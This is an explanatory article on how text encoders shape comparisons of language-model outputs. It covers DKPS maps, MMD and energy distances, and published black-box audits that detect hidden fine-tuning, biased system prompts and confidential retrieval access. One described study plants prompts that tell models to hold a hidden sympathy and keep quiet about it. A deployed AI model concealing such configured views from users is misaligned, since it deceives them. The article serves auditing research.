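# Choosing an encoder to compare language-model outputs: general-purpose or domain-specific

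## How an encoder turns model outputs into distances

The companies behind the strongest language models mostly let outsiders only send prompts and read the answers. Anyone who wants to know whether two models differ, whether a provider has changed a model without saying so, or which of several models wrote a given text must work from those answers. Raw answers are hard to compare because two models can give the same advice in different words, or different advice in almost the same words. Counting matching characters gives misleading results in both cases.

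Researchers often compare language models' outputs using an *embedding function*, or *encoder*, which turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers (a vector). The distance between two vectors can then measure how much the two texts differ. Researchers send the same prompts, or *queries*, to every model, encode the *responses*, and compute the distances between them. In the final step, the *readout*, they use the vectors to draw a conclusion about the models, for example by clustering the vectors or training a classifier on them.

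Many studies use a *general-purpose sentence encoder*, trained on broad text to give passages with similar meanings nearby vectors. Others use a *domain-specific encoder*, trained on text from one field, such as finance or radiology. The choice matters because if the encoder removes a difference between two outputs, no later analysis of their vectors can recover it.

### Training on pairs of texts

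An encoder first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer neural network then computes a vector for each token, based on the token and those around it. A *pooling* step combines these vectors into one, usually by averaging them.

Averaging the output of an ordinary language network does not give a good encoder. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, tried this with BERT, a widely used transformer, and compared the resulting similarities with human ratings of how close pairs of sentences are in meaning. The rank correlation averaged 0.55 over seven datasets, lower than the 0.61 they got from GloVe, an older method that gives each word one vector regardless of context. They then trained the same network on about a million sentence pairs labelled "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral", and the correlation rose to 0.75.

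Another of their training schemes uses triplets: an anchor sentence, a sentence that should lie close to it and a sentence that should lie far away. If a, p and n are the vectors of the three, the training loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + 1, 0)

where ‖a − p‖ is the distance between a and p. The loss reaches zero once n lies at least 1 further from the anchor than p does. Nothing else about the texts enters the formula, so whoever picks the triplets also decides what "similar" will mean.

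Newer encoders apply the same idea at a much larger scale. Nussbaum, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Nomic Embed*, published the full recipe for nomic-embed-text-v1, whose successor, version 1.5, appears in several experiments on comparing models. They collected 470 million pairs of texts that belong together, such as the title and body of an encyclopedia article, and filtered out about half as too noisy. Training then ran in batches of 16,384 pairs. For a text q with partner d, the loss is

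−log [ exp(s(q, d)/τ) / Σ exp(s(q, d′)/τ) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity (explained below), τ is a constant that sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity, and the sum runs over all documents d′ in the batch, including d. The loss is small only when q is much closer to d than to any other document in the batch.

A further round of training used 1.6 million examples from smaller, higher-quality datasets, with seven negatives for each. For search data, Nussbaum and colleagues picked *hard negatives*, which are incorrect documents that resemble the correct one. Random negatives are usually about a different topic, so an encoder can achieve a low loss by representing little besides topic. With hard negatives, it must also represent finer distinctions, but only those needed to tell these particular negatives from the correct documents.

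The method for training encoders has changed less than the training data. For *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues used a language model to write about 150 million training pairs and kept about 12 million of the better ones for the second round of training. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) still describes contrastive training in stages, with hard negatives.

Someone still has to decide what counts as similar. Nussbaum and colleagues give the query "What is the capital of France?" and two candidate neighbours, a rewording of the question and the sentence "Paris is the capital of France." The rewording should be nearer if the task is finding paraphrases, and the sentence about Paris should be nearer if the task is answering questions. Their encoder takes a short prefix that names the task, and the encoders of Zhang and colleagues accept a written instruction. Baidya (2026) writes in *Choosing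 a Text Embedding Model* that what counts as similar for an encoder depends entirely on what its developers trained it to do.

None of these recipes trains the encoder to separate two models' answers to the same question. Two competent answers share their topic and most of their content, so they resemble the pairs that training treats as matches.

### Angle and straight-line distance

*Cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. *Euclidean distance* is the straight-line distance between the vectors' end points, so it also depends on their lengths.

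The vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1. Their cosine similarity is 0.8, and their Euclidean distance is √(0.2² + 0.6²), or about 0.63. For vectors of length 1, each measure determines the other, because the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine (here 0.4 = 2 − 1.6). So it is unsurprising that Reimers and Gurevych got roughly the same results with both.

The choice between Euclidean distance and cosine similarity starts to matter when vectors are averaged. The average of several vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1 unless they are all identical, and it gets shorter the more they scatter. A model that answers consistently and one that answers erratically can therefore have averages that point in the same direction but differ in length. Euclidean distance reflects that difference, but cosine similarity misses it because it compares only direction.

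### From responses to a map of models

The *data kernel perspective space* (DKPS) is a map in which each model is a single point. *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues, 2024) builds it as follows.

1. Choose m queries and send every one of them to each of the n models, r times over.
2. Encode every response as a vector of p numbers.
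3. For each model and each query, average the r vectors. Stacking a model's m averages as rows gives an m × p matrix X(i), which represents model i.
4. For every two models i and i′, compute D(i, i′) = (1/m) × ‖X(i) − X(i′)‖, where the bars now denote the Frobenius norm: subtract one matrix from the other, square every entry, add up the squares and take the square root.
5. Apply *multidimensional scaling*, a method that looks for n points in a space of few dimensions, often a plane, whose mutual distances match the table D as closely as possible.

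Suppose there are two queries and the encoder produces two-number vectors. Model A has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and model B has (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). Their rows match on the second query and differ by (0.4, −0.8) on the first, so the Frobenius norm of the difference is √(0.16 + 0.64), or about 0.89. Dividing by m = 2 gives a distance of about 0.45. On the finished map, only the distances between models have meaning, and they hold for the chosen queries and encoder.

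Acharyya and colleagues tested the procedure on up to 50 variants of one model, LLaMA-3-8B-Chat, that differed only in a fixed sentence about the statistician R. A. Fisher placed before each query. They asked each variant up to 174 questions about Fisher, 50 times each. They treated the map from the full data as the truth and measured how much maps from smaller samples differed from it. More responses per query brought the maps closer to the full-data map, but adding queries appeared to help more than adding responses to the same queries, for about the same effort. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, therefore collected only one response per query and used more queries instead.

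Published versions use different scaling factors. *Data Kernel Perspective Space Performance Guarantees for Synthetic Data from Transformer Models* (2026) divides by m, while Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2026) divide by √m in *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*. For a fixed set of queries, this choice changes only the size of the map. But suppose two models differ by about the same amount δ on each of m queries. The Frobenius norm is then √m × δ, so dividing by m gives δ/√m, which shrinks towards zero as m grows, whereas dividing by √m gives δ. Comparing distances across query sets of different sizes therefore requires dividing by √m.

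Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model given the same queries twice will produce slightly different averages. If γ is the total variance of the response vectors for a query and r is the number of responses per query, the squared distance between two such averages is 2γ/r on average. A raw distance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large a distance an unchanged model would produce. The error bound that Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues prove has one part that falls as either queries or responses increase, and another that falls only with the number of responses per query.

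### Testing whether two samples differ

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is a standard tool for that comparison. It computes features of each item in two samples, averages them within each sample and measures the distance between the two averages. If the features are the encoder's p numbers, the MMD for one query is the distance DKPS already uses, which is between average responses.

Richer features catch more. In practice researchers specify them through a *kernel*, a function that gives the similarity of two items directly:

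MMD² = (average similarity within sample A) + (average similarity within sample B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

With a suitable kernel, the population value is zero only if the two distributions of vectors are identical; equal averages are not enough. Kernels on strings don't need a neural encoder.

Two models' responses can have the same average but different distributions. Suppose the responses differ only along one direction, where model A's always sit at 0, while model B's sit at −1 half the time and at +1 the other half. Both average 0, so DKPS puts the models in the same place, although B never answers as A does. Helm and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that a distance between averages can miss a property that the averages do not reflect, and they suggest using a more expressive distance.

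*Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (Helm, Ohata and Priebe, 2026) uses the *energy distance*. This is twice the average distance between an A response and a B response, minus the average distance between two A responses, minus the average distance between two B responses. In the example, it equals 2 × 1 − 0 − 1 = 1, so it detects the difference.

To test whether an MMD or an energy distance reflects a real difference, a researcher can pool the two samples, randomly reassign the labels "A" and "B" many times, and recompute the distance each time. If the distance under the real labels is larger than, say, 95% of the distances under random labels, the test detects a difference. *Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a difference when one exists. It depends on the size of the difference, the number of responses and the false-alarm rate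 the researcher accepts. *Sensitivity* is a related measure of how small a difference a method can detect with a given number of responses.

### Why encoding can only lose information

All these distances operate on vectors, so none of them can use a feature of the text that the vectors lack. The 2026 paper by Helm, Ohata and Priebe contains a formula for the cost. Take two equally common classes of model, for example models with some hidden change and models without it. The lowest error rate that any classifier can reach from the encoded responses is

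(1 − TV) / 2

where TV is the *total variation distance* between the encoded classes. This is the largest gap, over all possible events, between an event's probability under one class and its probability under the other. If TV is 1, the classes never overlap and a perfect classifier exists. If TV is 0, the best available method is a coin toss. In between, the best strategy is to guess whichever class makes the observed outcome likelier, and the errors come from the overlap, half of 1 − TV.

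Encoding cannot increase TV, because any event about a vector is also an event about a text. For example, "the vector falls in this region" is the same event as "the text is one that the encoder places in this region". Some events about texts may have no equivalent event about vectors.

An encoder might give "5 mg" and "50 mg" the same vector. If one class of model always recommends 5 mg and the other always recommends 50 mg, a classifier that uses only those vectors will be wrong half the time, even though someone reading the text would make no errors.

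The loss can also be partial. Suppose the evidence is a single answer. In the first class, the answer is "5 mg" 60% of the time, "50 mg" 20% of the time and "ask a pharmacist" 20% of the time. In the second class, the figures are 20%, 40% and 40%. On the text, TV is 0.4 and the lowest error is 30%. The encoder merges the two doses into one outcome with probability 80% in the first class and 60% in the second, so TV drops to 0.2 and the lowest error rises to 40%.

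In a footnote, Helm and colleagues call modern sentence encoders "practically injective", meaning that few texts share exactly the same vector. Their theory makes a weaker assumption. To show that a classifier can beat chance, it assumes only that the encoded classes are not identical. Classifiers did beat chance in all three of their auditing tasks, which they take as indirect evidence for the assumption. Exact ties are probably rare, as they say, but many texts that differ only in their numbers get nearly identical vectors.

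In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 encoders questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, here 20% and 5%. The right answer's vector was nearer to the question's 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This test is harder than telling two numbers apart, because the encoder must also place the right one nearer to the question. But the team also used one of the Qwen3 encoders to encode a sentence about a shareholding with every whole number from 1 to 1,000 in it, and neighbouring versions had a similarity close to one. The similarities did not bunch up near one when they encoded the numbers without the sentence, so the shared context had accounted for most of the vector.

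The vectors still contain some information about the numbers. Deng and colleagues trained a linear regression to recover the number from the vector, and report adjusted R² values above 1. Such values are not meaningful as a measure of fit; the standard adjustment produces them when the vectors have more dimensions than there are test sentences. If we assume 300 test sentences, undoing the adjustment gives an ordinary R² of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 for the encoders built on large language models. A regression trained for the purpose can therefore recover the number from those vectors, even though the number affects them only slightly.

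### Weak encoders and blind ones

Faint and absent have very different consequences, and an invented example with one direction of the vector space shows why. Suppose that single responses scatter around their model's average with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the averages of two models differ by some amount along this direction. With N independent responses from each model, the standard error of the measured difference is 0.1 × √(2/N). Asking for a difference of three standard errors and solving for N gives

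N = 18 × noise² / difference²

| Difference between the averages | Responses needed per model |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 |
| 0.05 | 72 |
| 0.02 | 450 |
| 0.0002 | 4.5 million |
| 0 | no number is enough |

An encoder that separates the two models by 0.02 is weak. It needs 25 times as many responses as one that separates them by 0.1, but collecting 450 responses is often feasible. An encoder that separates them by exactly zero has a *blind spot*, which more data cannot fix. The term should also cover near-ties, such as the row for 0.0002, where the encoder is injective in theory but needs more responses than most projects can collect.

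The three-standard-error rule is a convention and does not guarantee detection. With 450 responses, a true difference of 0.02 equals about three standard errors. A test with a threshold of about two standard errors, which gives a 5% false-alarm rate, detects this difference roughly 85% of the time. A test with a threshold of three detects it only about half the time, because the measured value falls below its expected value as often as above it.

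The formula depends only on the ratio of noise to difference, so an encoder that doubles every distance, including the noise, has no advantage. The formula also requires the responses to be independent. A model set to always give its most probable answer returns the same text all 450 times, so the researcher needs different queries rather than more repeats.

### Three meanings of "specific"

If more data cannot fix an encoder's blind spot, the researcher has to use a different encoder. The obvious candidate is a more specific one, but "specific" can refer to three quite different kinds of training.

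An encoder can be specific to a field. Fin-E5, for example, is a general encoder, e5-mistral-7b-instruct, trained further on financial text. Such training may not help the encoder detect differences it previously missed, even within its field. In Deng and colleagues' number test, which used only financial questions, Fin-E5 showed no clear advantage over e5-mistral-7b-instruct.

An encoder can instead be specific to a property of text, whatever the field. A *style encoder*, for instance, is trained to place texts by the same author close together regardless of topic. Reimers and Gurevych trained an encoder to compare arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. Two arguments counted as similar only if both their claims and their reasoning matched. Averaged GloVe embeddings reached a rank correlation of 0.34 with human ratings of similarity. The smaller version of the trained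 encoder reached 0.74, but only 0.51 on a topic left out of its training. So an encoder trained for a property may still depend on the topics in its training data.

Finally, an encoder can be specific to the comparison itself. A *fine-tuned source classifier* is an encoder that researchers train further on labelled texts to identify which model wrote each one. The classifier learns the difference of interest directly, but unlike a general-purpose encoder, it needs labelled examples from the models being compared.

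Papers do not always distinguish these meanings. A figure caption in the 2024 paper by Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues attributes the maps to a "domain-specific embedding function". The paper uses nomic-embed-text-v1.5 for the language models and its sister nomic-embed-vision-v1.5 for a parallel experiment with image generators, so "domain" presumably means text as opposed to images. The text encoder is general-purpose, with no training on R. A. Fisher, statistics or any other special field.

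## Auditing hidden changes to a model with four general encoders

A provider can change a model's behaviour in ways that users cannot see. It can train the model further on new data, add standing instructions in a *system prompt* (text placed before every conversation), or connect the model to a collection of documents. In their 2026 paper on black-box classification, which also contains the error formula discussed earlier, Helm and colleagues tested whether an auditor who sees only responses can detect each of these changes. They ran their main experiments with one general-purpose encoder, nomic-embed-text-v1.5, then repeated part of the analysis with three others. The paper is one of the few that change the encoder while keeping the models, queries and responses the same.

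### Three audits

For the political-data audit, the team fine-tuned 100 copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, using *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each copy was trained on 500 questions and answers from Yahoo Answers. For half of the copies, all 500 came from five harmless categories, such as health and sports. For the other half, between 10% and 100% came from "Politics & Government", which stood in for sensitive material. The auditor has to identify which copies were trained on any political data.

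The system-prompt audit covers 100 configurations of one model from Mistral. Each configuration has its own four-sentence prompt, which specifies a field of expertise, an audience and a set of values, then ends with a generic line. The values sentence tells the model to present options on their merits in the neutral half, and to prefer "time-tested, natural approaches" when giving advice in the biased half. The fields range from cooking to personal finance and occur equally often in both halves, so the field alone does not indicate whether a prompt is biased.

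The retrieval audit uses 120 customer-support bots for an invented company. Every bot looks up passages in the company's public documents before it answers, and 60 of the bots can also search confidential finance files, confidential personnel files or both (20 bots each). Each bot gets a random 70–80% of every collection it may use, so two bots with the same permissions differ a little. The public documents include annual reports and job postings, so a bot without confidential access can still give informed answers to many questions about money and staff.

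In all three audits, every model answered the same 200 queries with at most 128 tokens. The team set the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero, so each model always chose the most likely next token. They encoded the responses, summed the squared distances between models over the queries, and placed the models on a map much as in DKPS. They then trained a *random forest*, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on models whose status they had revealed, and used it to predict the status of the rest.

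The main experiments used up to 80 such labelled models. An outside auditor would rarely have that many examples of a system with and without the suspected change, though an auditor who can build similar systems could make them.

### Finding the queries that reveal a change

Helm and colleagues designed half of the queries in each audit, called *signal* queries, to bring out the hidden difference. In the system-prompt audit, signal queries ask for advice, for example on choosing a multivitamin. A filter removed any query containing words such as "natural" or "organic", so that the query itself would not invite the biased answer. In the other audits, signal queries ask about politics, or about matters such as revenue forecasts and salary bands.

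The remaining half are *orthogonal* queries, such as "What is the square root of 144?", which both classes of model should answer the same way. For the political-data audit, the team took trivia questions, removed those with words related to the training categories, and paired each remaining one with a political question of similar or shorter length.

A real auditor does not have this division ready-made. In their 2024 paper on DKPS, Helm and colleagues expected that nobody could tell in advance which queries would work best without some prior understanding of the models. The *discriminative factorization* in the 2026 paper is a way to estimate it from the responses. It splits the squared distance between the answers of two models f and f′ to a query q into a part that depends on the query and a part that depends on the models:

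d²(f, f′; q) = Σ α_ℓ(q) × φ_ℓ(f, f′)

The sum runs over r directions in which the models can differ. φ_ℓ is the difference between the two models along direction ℓ, and α_ℓ, the query's *loading*, is how strongly the query reveals that difference. Suppose there is only one direction, and the difference φ between a neutral and a biased model is 1. If the multivitamin question has a loading of 0.3 and the square-root question has a loading of 0, the squared distances are 0.3 and 0. Asking more arithmetic questions would not separate these two models, however many were added.

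With one direction, a random set of m queries is useless only if every query in it has a loading of zero. If a share ρ of all queries are like that, this happens with probability ρ^m. More generally, the probability that even the best classifier does no better than a coin toss is at most

r × ρ^m + γ(n)

when each direction has the same ρ. The term γ(n) covers the risk of having too few labelled models, n, and shrinks as n grows. For ρ = 0.7 and r = 1, the first term is 0.7 with one query, 0.17 with five and 0.03 with ten.

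More queries do not reduce γ(n). The team showed this with simulated models that each had r hidden yes-or-no traits and a class that depended on all r traits together. Ten traits have 1,024 combinations, and a classifier trained on only 100 models stayed near chance no matter how many queries it used.

To estimate the loadings, the team used the distances between models to build a matrix with one row per query. They then applied a *singular value decomposition*, which finds the main patterns in a table of numbers. One pattern dominated in all three audits, so they set r to 1. They then fitted two overlapping bell curves to the sizes of the loadings to separate the queries with loadings near zero from those with larger ones.

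A single direction is expected in the political-data and system-prompt audits, which each have one designed difference. It is more surprising in the retrieval audit, where finance and personnel files were separate secrets. The responses did contain a second pattern that distinguished finance from personnel, but the first pattern was 3.7 times as strong, and both kinds of signal query loaded on it. The main difference may be that one bot gives a specific internal figure and the other says it has no such information, whatever the subject.

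The estimated grouping was rough but useful. When the team drew queries only from the group with larger loadings, the error was never higher than with queries drawn from all 200. With queries from the near-zero group, the error was never lower than with either of these. In the retrieval audit, ten queries from the larger-loading group brought the error close to zero, while about 20 from the near-zero group left it above 10%. The designed signal queries did better than the larger-loading group in every audit.

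The classifier beat chance even on queries designed to be orthogonal, so few queries are completely uninformative. Fine-tuning on political answers, for instance, may also change how a model phrases an answer about geography. In the system-prompt audit, GPT-4o-mini wrote the prompts for the two classes separately, with the values sentence already fixed, and may have worded the other three sentences to suit it. The classifier could then beat chance by picking up traces of those sentences as well as of the values. Helm and colleagues call the values sentence the only systematic difference, but they do not report a test of the other three.

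### Changing the encoder

These results support the assumption that encoding preserves some difference between the classes, but only for nomic-embed-text-v1.5, which the team used in all the classification experiments. For the other three encoders, the team re-encoded the same responses but only re-estimated the query groups.

Nomic's encoder produces vectors with 768 entries. Among the alternatives, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is a small open encoder with 22 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) and 384-entry vectors. bge-large-en-v1.5 is also open, with 335 million parameters and 1,024-entry vectors. text-embedding-3-small is a commercial encoder from OpenAI with 1,536-entry vectors and an undisclosed number of parameters. The table gives the *balanced accuracy* of the estimated query groups, which is the average of the share of signal queries placed in the right group and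 the same share for orthogonal queries. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Encoder | Political data | System prompts | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| nomic-embed-text-v1.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Because each audit has 100 queries of each kind, a score of 0.71 means that about 142 of the 200 queries were grouped correctly. In ten of the twelve cells, the agreement with the design was very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≤ 0.0001 in a permutation test). Both exceptions are in the system-prompt audit. MiniLM grouped about 92 queries correctly, which is consistent with guessing (p = 0.25). OpenAI's encoder grouped about 116 correctly. Helm and colleagues count this as a failure too, but its p-value of 0.048 is just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the agreement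 is better described as weak than absent.

The choice of encoder made little difference in the other two audits. The gap between the best and worst encoder was 0.06 in both, compared with 0.25 for system prompts. A score based on 200 queries has a standard error of about 0.03, so small gaps, such as nomic's 0.71 against bge's 0.65 on system prompts, could be partly due to chance, but the gap between nomic and MiniLM is too large for chance to explain.

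System prompts were probably the hard case because of how they change the answers. A bot with access to confidential files can state a forecast that another bot does not have, which changes the content of the answer. The biased prompt keeps the topic the same but changes which options the model recommends, and the models with and without the bias may still recommend many of the same things. The four-sentence prompts also differ in their fields of expertise, which may move the vectors more than the values sentence does. An encoder that mainly represents topic would then place models far apart for reasons unrelated to the bias.

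Size does not account for the ranking, though four encoders are too few to establish a rule. MiniLM, the smallest encoder, came last on system prompts and retrieval, but it beat bge-large, which has about 15 times as many parameters, on political data. OpenAI's encoder, which has the longest vectors, came first on political data and third on system prompts and retrieval. Nomic's encoder was first or close to first on all three. It may have had a slight advantage, because the team developed the method with it and the bots in the retrieval audit also used it to look up their documents.

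### Sorting queries and classifying models

The scores in the table measure agreement about which queries are informative, not how accurately an auditor would identify biased models. MiniLM's 0.46 therefore does not mean that an auditor using MiniLM would have done no better than chance. Helm and colleagues did not publish auditing accuracy for the three alternative encoders.

An encoder can fail at sorting queries and still be useful for classifying models, because the sorting depends on the strongest pattern in the distances. If the strongest pattern in MiniLM's vectors reflects fields of expertise, the sorting fails, but a weaker pattern could still hold the bias, and a classifier with enough labelled models might find it. MiniLM would then be a weak encoder for this audit. It may instead have a blind spot, giving biased and neutral advice nearly the same vectors, in which case no classifier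 would help. Training the same classifiers on MiniLM's vectors for all 100 signal queries would largely distinguish the two cases, and it would take little extra work because the responses and their encodings already exist.

### More queries, other distances, other classifiers

The number of queries made a large difference to classification with nomic's encoder. The team drew m queries from the designed signal set, trained on 70% of the models and tested on the other 30%. The table shows mean accuracy over 50 repetitions. The system-prompt figures come from ministral-8b, which the team used for all their robustness checks, including the comparison of encoders. The main experiments used mistral-small.

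| Audit and classifier | m = 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political data, random forest | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| System prompts, random forest | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| System prompts, linear SVM | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| System prompts, nearest neighbour | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Retrieval, random forest | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

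A single well-chosen question was enough to classify 83% of the retrieval bots correctly, and ten questions classified nearly all of them. Accuracy in the system-prompt audit started at 61%, little better than chance, and reached 96% with 100 questions. So nomic's encoder did retain the effect of one sentence of values, but only faintly in each response. It is weak for this audit, in the sense used earlier, but has no blind spot, and more queries made up for the weakness.

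Accuracy on political data levelled off at about 0.9 with every classifier. The hardest copies to classify are probably those trained on only 50 political examples out of 500. The random forest's accuracy on this audit did not improve beyond about 50 queries.

The choice of classifier also mattered when the signal was faint. A *linear support vector machine* (SVM), which separates the classes with a flat boundary, got all the system prompts right with 100 queries. The *nearest-neighbour* method, which copies the label of the closest known model, reached 85%. The SVM reached 81% with ten queries and passed 85% with 25. For retrieval, all the classifiers scored at least 0.99 with ten or more queries.

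The team also tried five measures of distance between two responses. Two of them, cosine and squared Euclidean distance, are equivalent here because the vectors have length 1. Across the five measures, balanced accuracy in sorting the queries ranged from 0.71 to 0.76 for political data, 0.67 to 0.76 for system prompts, and 0.62 to 0.70 for retrieval. Changing the distance measure had about as much effect as changing the encoder for political data and retrieval, but for system prompts, changing the encoder had nearly three times as much effect.

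The comparison of distances is a weak test because, at temperature zero, a model gives only one response per query. The energy distance and MMD therefore have no spread of responses to compare, so their advantage over simpler measures cannot appear.

The estimate of ρ, the share of uninformative queries, was less stable than the sorting. For system prompts it was 0.41 with squared Euclidean distance and 0.17 with ordinary Euclidean distance, although half of the queries were orthogonal by design. The estimate is also a poor guide to difficulty. With nomic's encoder, ρ was highest for retrieval (0.69), the easiest audit, and lowest for system prompts, where single questions worked worst. The formula with ρ^m accounts for how many queries carry any signal, but not for how strong the signal is. Helm and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a future version that adds up the loadings instead.

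The encoder, queries, distance and classifier can't be ranked by their effect on an audit's accuracy, because the encoder and the distance measure have scores only for sorting queries. On system prompts, going from 1 to 100 queries raised the random forest's accuracy by 0.35, and the choice of classifier made a difference of up to 0.15 at 100 queries. The encoder's 0.25 is on a different scale, so it can't be compared with those numbers.

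Longer responses could also change the results. A limit of 128 tokens cuts off many responses to advice questions after the first few suggestions, so the audit misses any bias that appears only later. Longer responses would contain more evidence, but the encoder would have to compress them into a vector of the same length.

### An audit with repeated answers

In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) used a general-purpose sentence encoder and no labelled models to look for ideological instructions in system prompts. For each topic, they asked five open questions, such as what role religious leaders should play in a crisis, and collected several responses to each from the same model before and after a possible change. They averaged the vectors of each batch and computed the cosine similarity between the two averages. They used a permutation test to check whether the similarity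 was too low to be due to chance.

For GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the test gave the right answer in 95% to 98% of comparisons when the changed prompt gave the model a religious outlook. It was right in 98% to 100% when the prompt instead made the model sympathetic to a political controversy or conspiracy theory, and usually told the model to keep quiet about it. For Grok 4, Kröger and Barkett rewrote the long prompt published by its developer, xAI, to favour conservative Christian views, and the test made no errors in 50 comparisons.

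Five questions were enough here, whereas nomic's vectors with five queries gave at most 70% in the system-prompt audit. But that audit was harder. Kröger and Barkett's control used the same prompt in both batches, so their test only had to detect that something had changed. In the audit by Helm and colleagues, every prompt was different, and the classifier had to pick out one particular difference.

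A test that detects any change will also flag trivial ones. Kröger and Barkett warn of this, citing Levin and colleagues, who devised the test and found that even typos in a system prompt can cause a detectable shift. Kröger and Barkett's experiments would have been more informative with a second control in which the prompt gained a sentence of the same length with no ideological content. The high accuracy shows that a general encoder retains the effect of these prompts, but an auditor cannot tell from the test whether the change is ideological.

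### What a specialised encoder might add

All the encoders in these audits are general-purpose. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test of a domain-specific or style encoder on the three tasks of Helm and colleagues. Larger studies have not filled this gap. *From the Zoo to the BULLPEN* (Ro, Cui and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) profiled 260 open models by averaging their encoded answers to benchmark questions, then used these profiles to predict properties such as answer length and refusal rate. On 20 tasks about behaviour, style and origin, the profiles scored 0.48 on average, where 0 means no better than random vectors. The best earlier method scored 0.35. When the researchers gave each model another model's answers, the score fell to about zero, so the information came from the model's own text. But all these results use one encoder, bge-base-en-v1.5. Ro and colleagues list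 this as a limitation and say stronger encoders may capture more.

The closest evidence on specialised encoders comes from argument retrieval. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested how well encoders find arguments that support a given claim, or arguments that attack it. Arguments on both sides share a topic and much of their vocabulary, rather like the answers of neutral and biased advisers. General encoders did poorly. Even with a written instruction to find one side, 39.7% of the arguments Qwen3-Embedding-8B retrieved were on the right topic but the wrong side.

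The team then trained the encoders on triplets in which the negative was always an argument on the same claim with the opposite stance. For BGE-Large, the share of correct arguments among those retrieved rose from 0.419 to 0.822 on held-out data of the same kind. For the Qwen encoder, it reached 0.95, and wrong-side arguments fell to 2%. These encoders can therefore capture stance well enough to be useful when trained to do so, although their general training had captured it only weakly.

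On another test set, however, the training raised the share of retrieved arguments with the right stance but the wrong topic from 5.6% to 12.9% for the Qwen encoder, and from 7.5% to 22.6% for a third encoder, Instructor-XL. Sparacino and colleagues call this "topical collapse". They reduced it in sufficiently powerful encoders by training with more varied negatives and with arguments that a language model had rewritten to take the other side.

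Losing some information about the topic might matter less in an audit. The auditor compares responses to the same query, so the topic is largely fixed, and an encoder that ignored it would remove variation unrelated to the bias. But stance training might not help, because a preference for natural remedies is not quite the same as supporting or attacking a claim. An auditor who does not know what has changed also cannot choose training examples that show the difference.

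## Inferring a model's training subject and benchmark scores from its answers

People who share fine-tuned models often say little about the training data, so outsiders may have to infer it from the model's behavior. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, tested whether a model's answers to everyday questions reveal the subject of that data. Unlike the political-data audit, this study used only neutral questions and tested the classifier on models whose training datasets were new to it.

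### Recognising the subject of an unfamiliar dataset

Rane made 36 LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, using 18 public datasets in five subjects: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing. Rane trained two fine-tunes for each dataset on the same sample of text, but with different random starting weights and data order.

Every fine-tune answered 200 prompts that avoid the vocabulary of all five subjects, such as "Describe your morning routine". Rane encoded the answers, each at most 64 tokens long, with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the encoder that did worst at sorting queries in the system-prompt audit. Averaging the 200 vectors gave 384 numbers for each model, and Rane added 71 other features of the output, such as answer lengths, the frequencies of common tokens and the model's uncertainty about the next token. For comparison, Rane also computed statistics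 of the models' *activations* (the values inside a network as it processes text) and of the changes fine-tuning made to their weights.

Rane then used logistic regression, which separates classes with flat boundaries, to predict each model's subject in a *leave-one-dataset-out* test. Rane set aside both models fine-tuned on one dataset, trained the classifier on the other 34, and used it to classify those two. Repeating this for every dataset gives 36 predictions. To classify a model trained on the medical dataset PubMedQA, for example, the classifier must rely on what that model shares with models trained on the other three medical datasets.

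Holding out one model at a time would have given a misleading result, because the model's twin, trained on the same dataset, would still have been in the classifier's training set with the right label. Rane got 100% accuracy this way in a pilot, but a control with shuffled labels showed that the classifier was recognising datasets rather than subjects. Rane's classifiers could match a model to its twin's dataset 94% of the time from output features and every time from activations or weights, compared with about 6% for guessing.

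Recognising the subject of a new dataset was harder. Guessing would give 20%.

| Features | Correct out of 36 | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All output features | 23 | 64% | 42–86% |
| Average MiniLM vector alone | 22 | 61% | 39–83% |
| Activation statistics | 22 | 61% | 42–81% |
| Weight statistics | 15 | 42% | 19–64% |

The intervals are wide because twins are not independent, so the effective sample size is 18 datasets. The top three rows differ by a single model, too little to rank them. The interval for the weight statistics includes 20%, so they may contain no usable information about the subject. The result for the output features held up in two further checks. Accuracy was 63% after Rane added a third fine-tune per dataset, trained on a fresh sample of text, and the classifier was right on 8 out of 10 fine-tunes with a smaller or larger set of added weights.

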